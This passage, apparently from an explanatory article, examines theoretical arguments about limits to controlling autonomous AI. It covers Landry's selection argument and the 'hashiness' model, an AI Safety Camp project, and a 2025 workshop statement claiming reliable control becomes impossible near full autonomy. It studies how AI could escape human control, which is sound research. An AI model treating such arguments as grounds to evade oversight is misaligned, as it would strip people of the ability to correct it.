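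Whether the real system can be controlled therefore depends on how strongly it mixes its inputs and how many of its possible outcomes are safe. A theorem about the model would apply to real AI only if someone also showed that an autonomous AI and its surroundings must fall in the uncontrollable range. Engineers usually try to build the opposite kind of system, in which similar inputs have similar effects.

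High hashiness would also weaken the rest of Landry's argument. Natural selection works only if copies of a successful part tend to succeed too. If any small difference scrambled the outcome, a part that spread well in one factory would do no better than average in the next, and selection could not favor it. The argument therefore holds only if the world is regular enough for selection to work but too irregular for an intelligent controller to notice the trend. This is possible, since evolution can exploit a pattern that nobody has identified, but it is a much more specific condition than general unpredictability.

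The project's organisers hoped to draft at least one paper by April 2025. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* calls the result "a first, exploratory step" towards finding out which parameters matter for controlling an agent. The Louisville workshop that June included a session on toy models by Thibaud Veron, who had worked on the project. Sandberg's talk, "Do any of them actually tell us anything?", was about theoretical limits to control.

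No proof or paper appears to have followed. The *Limits to Control Workshop* page lists a paper on control limits by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Veron as "forthcoming", and a later copy of the page still has only a placeholder for the proceedings. The participants did write a public statement, summarised in Horizon Omega's *HΩ 2025 Review*, in which they argue that reliable control eventually becomes impossible in principle as AI systems approach full autonomy. They describe the thresholds at which this happens as unknown and call for urgent work to map them.
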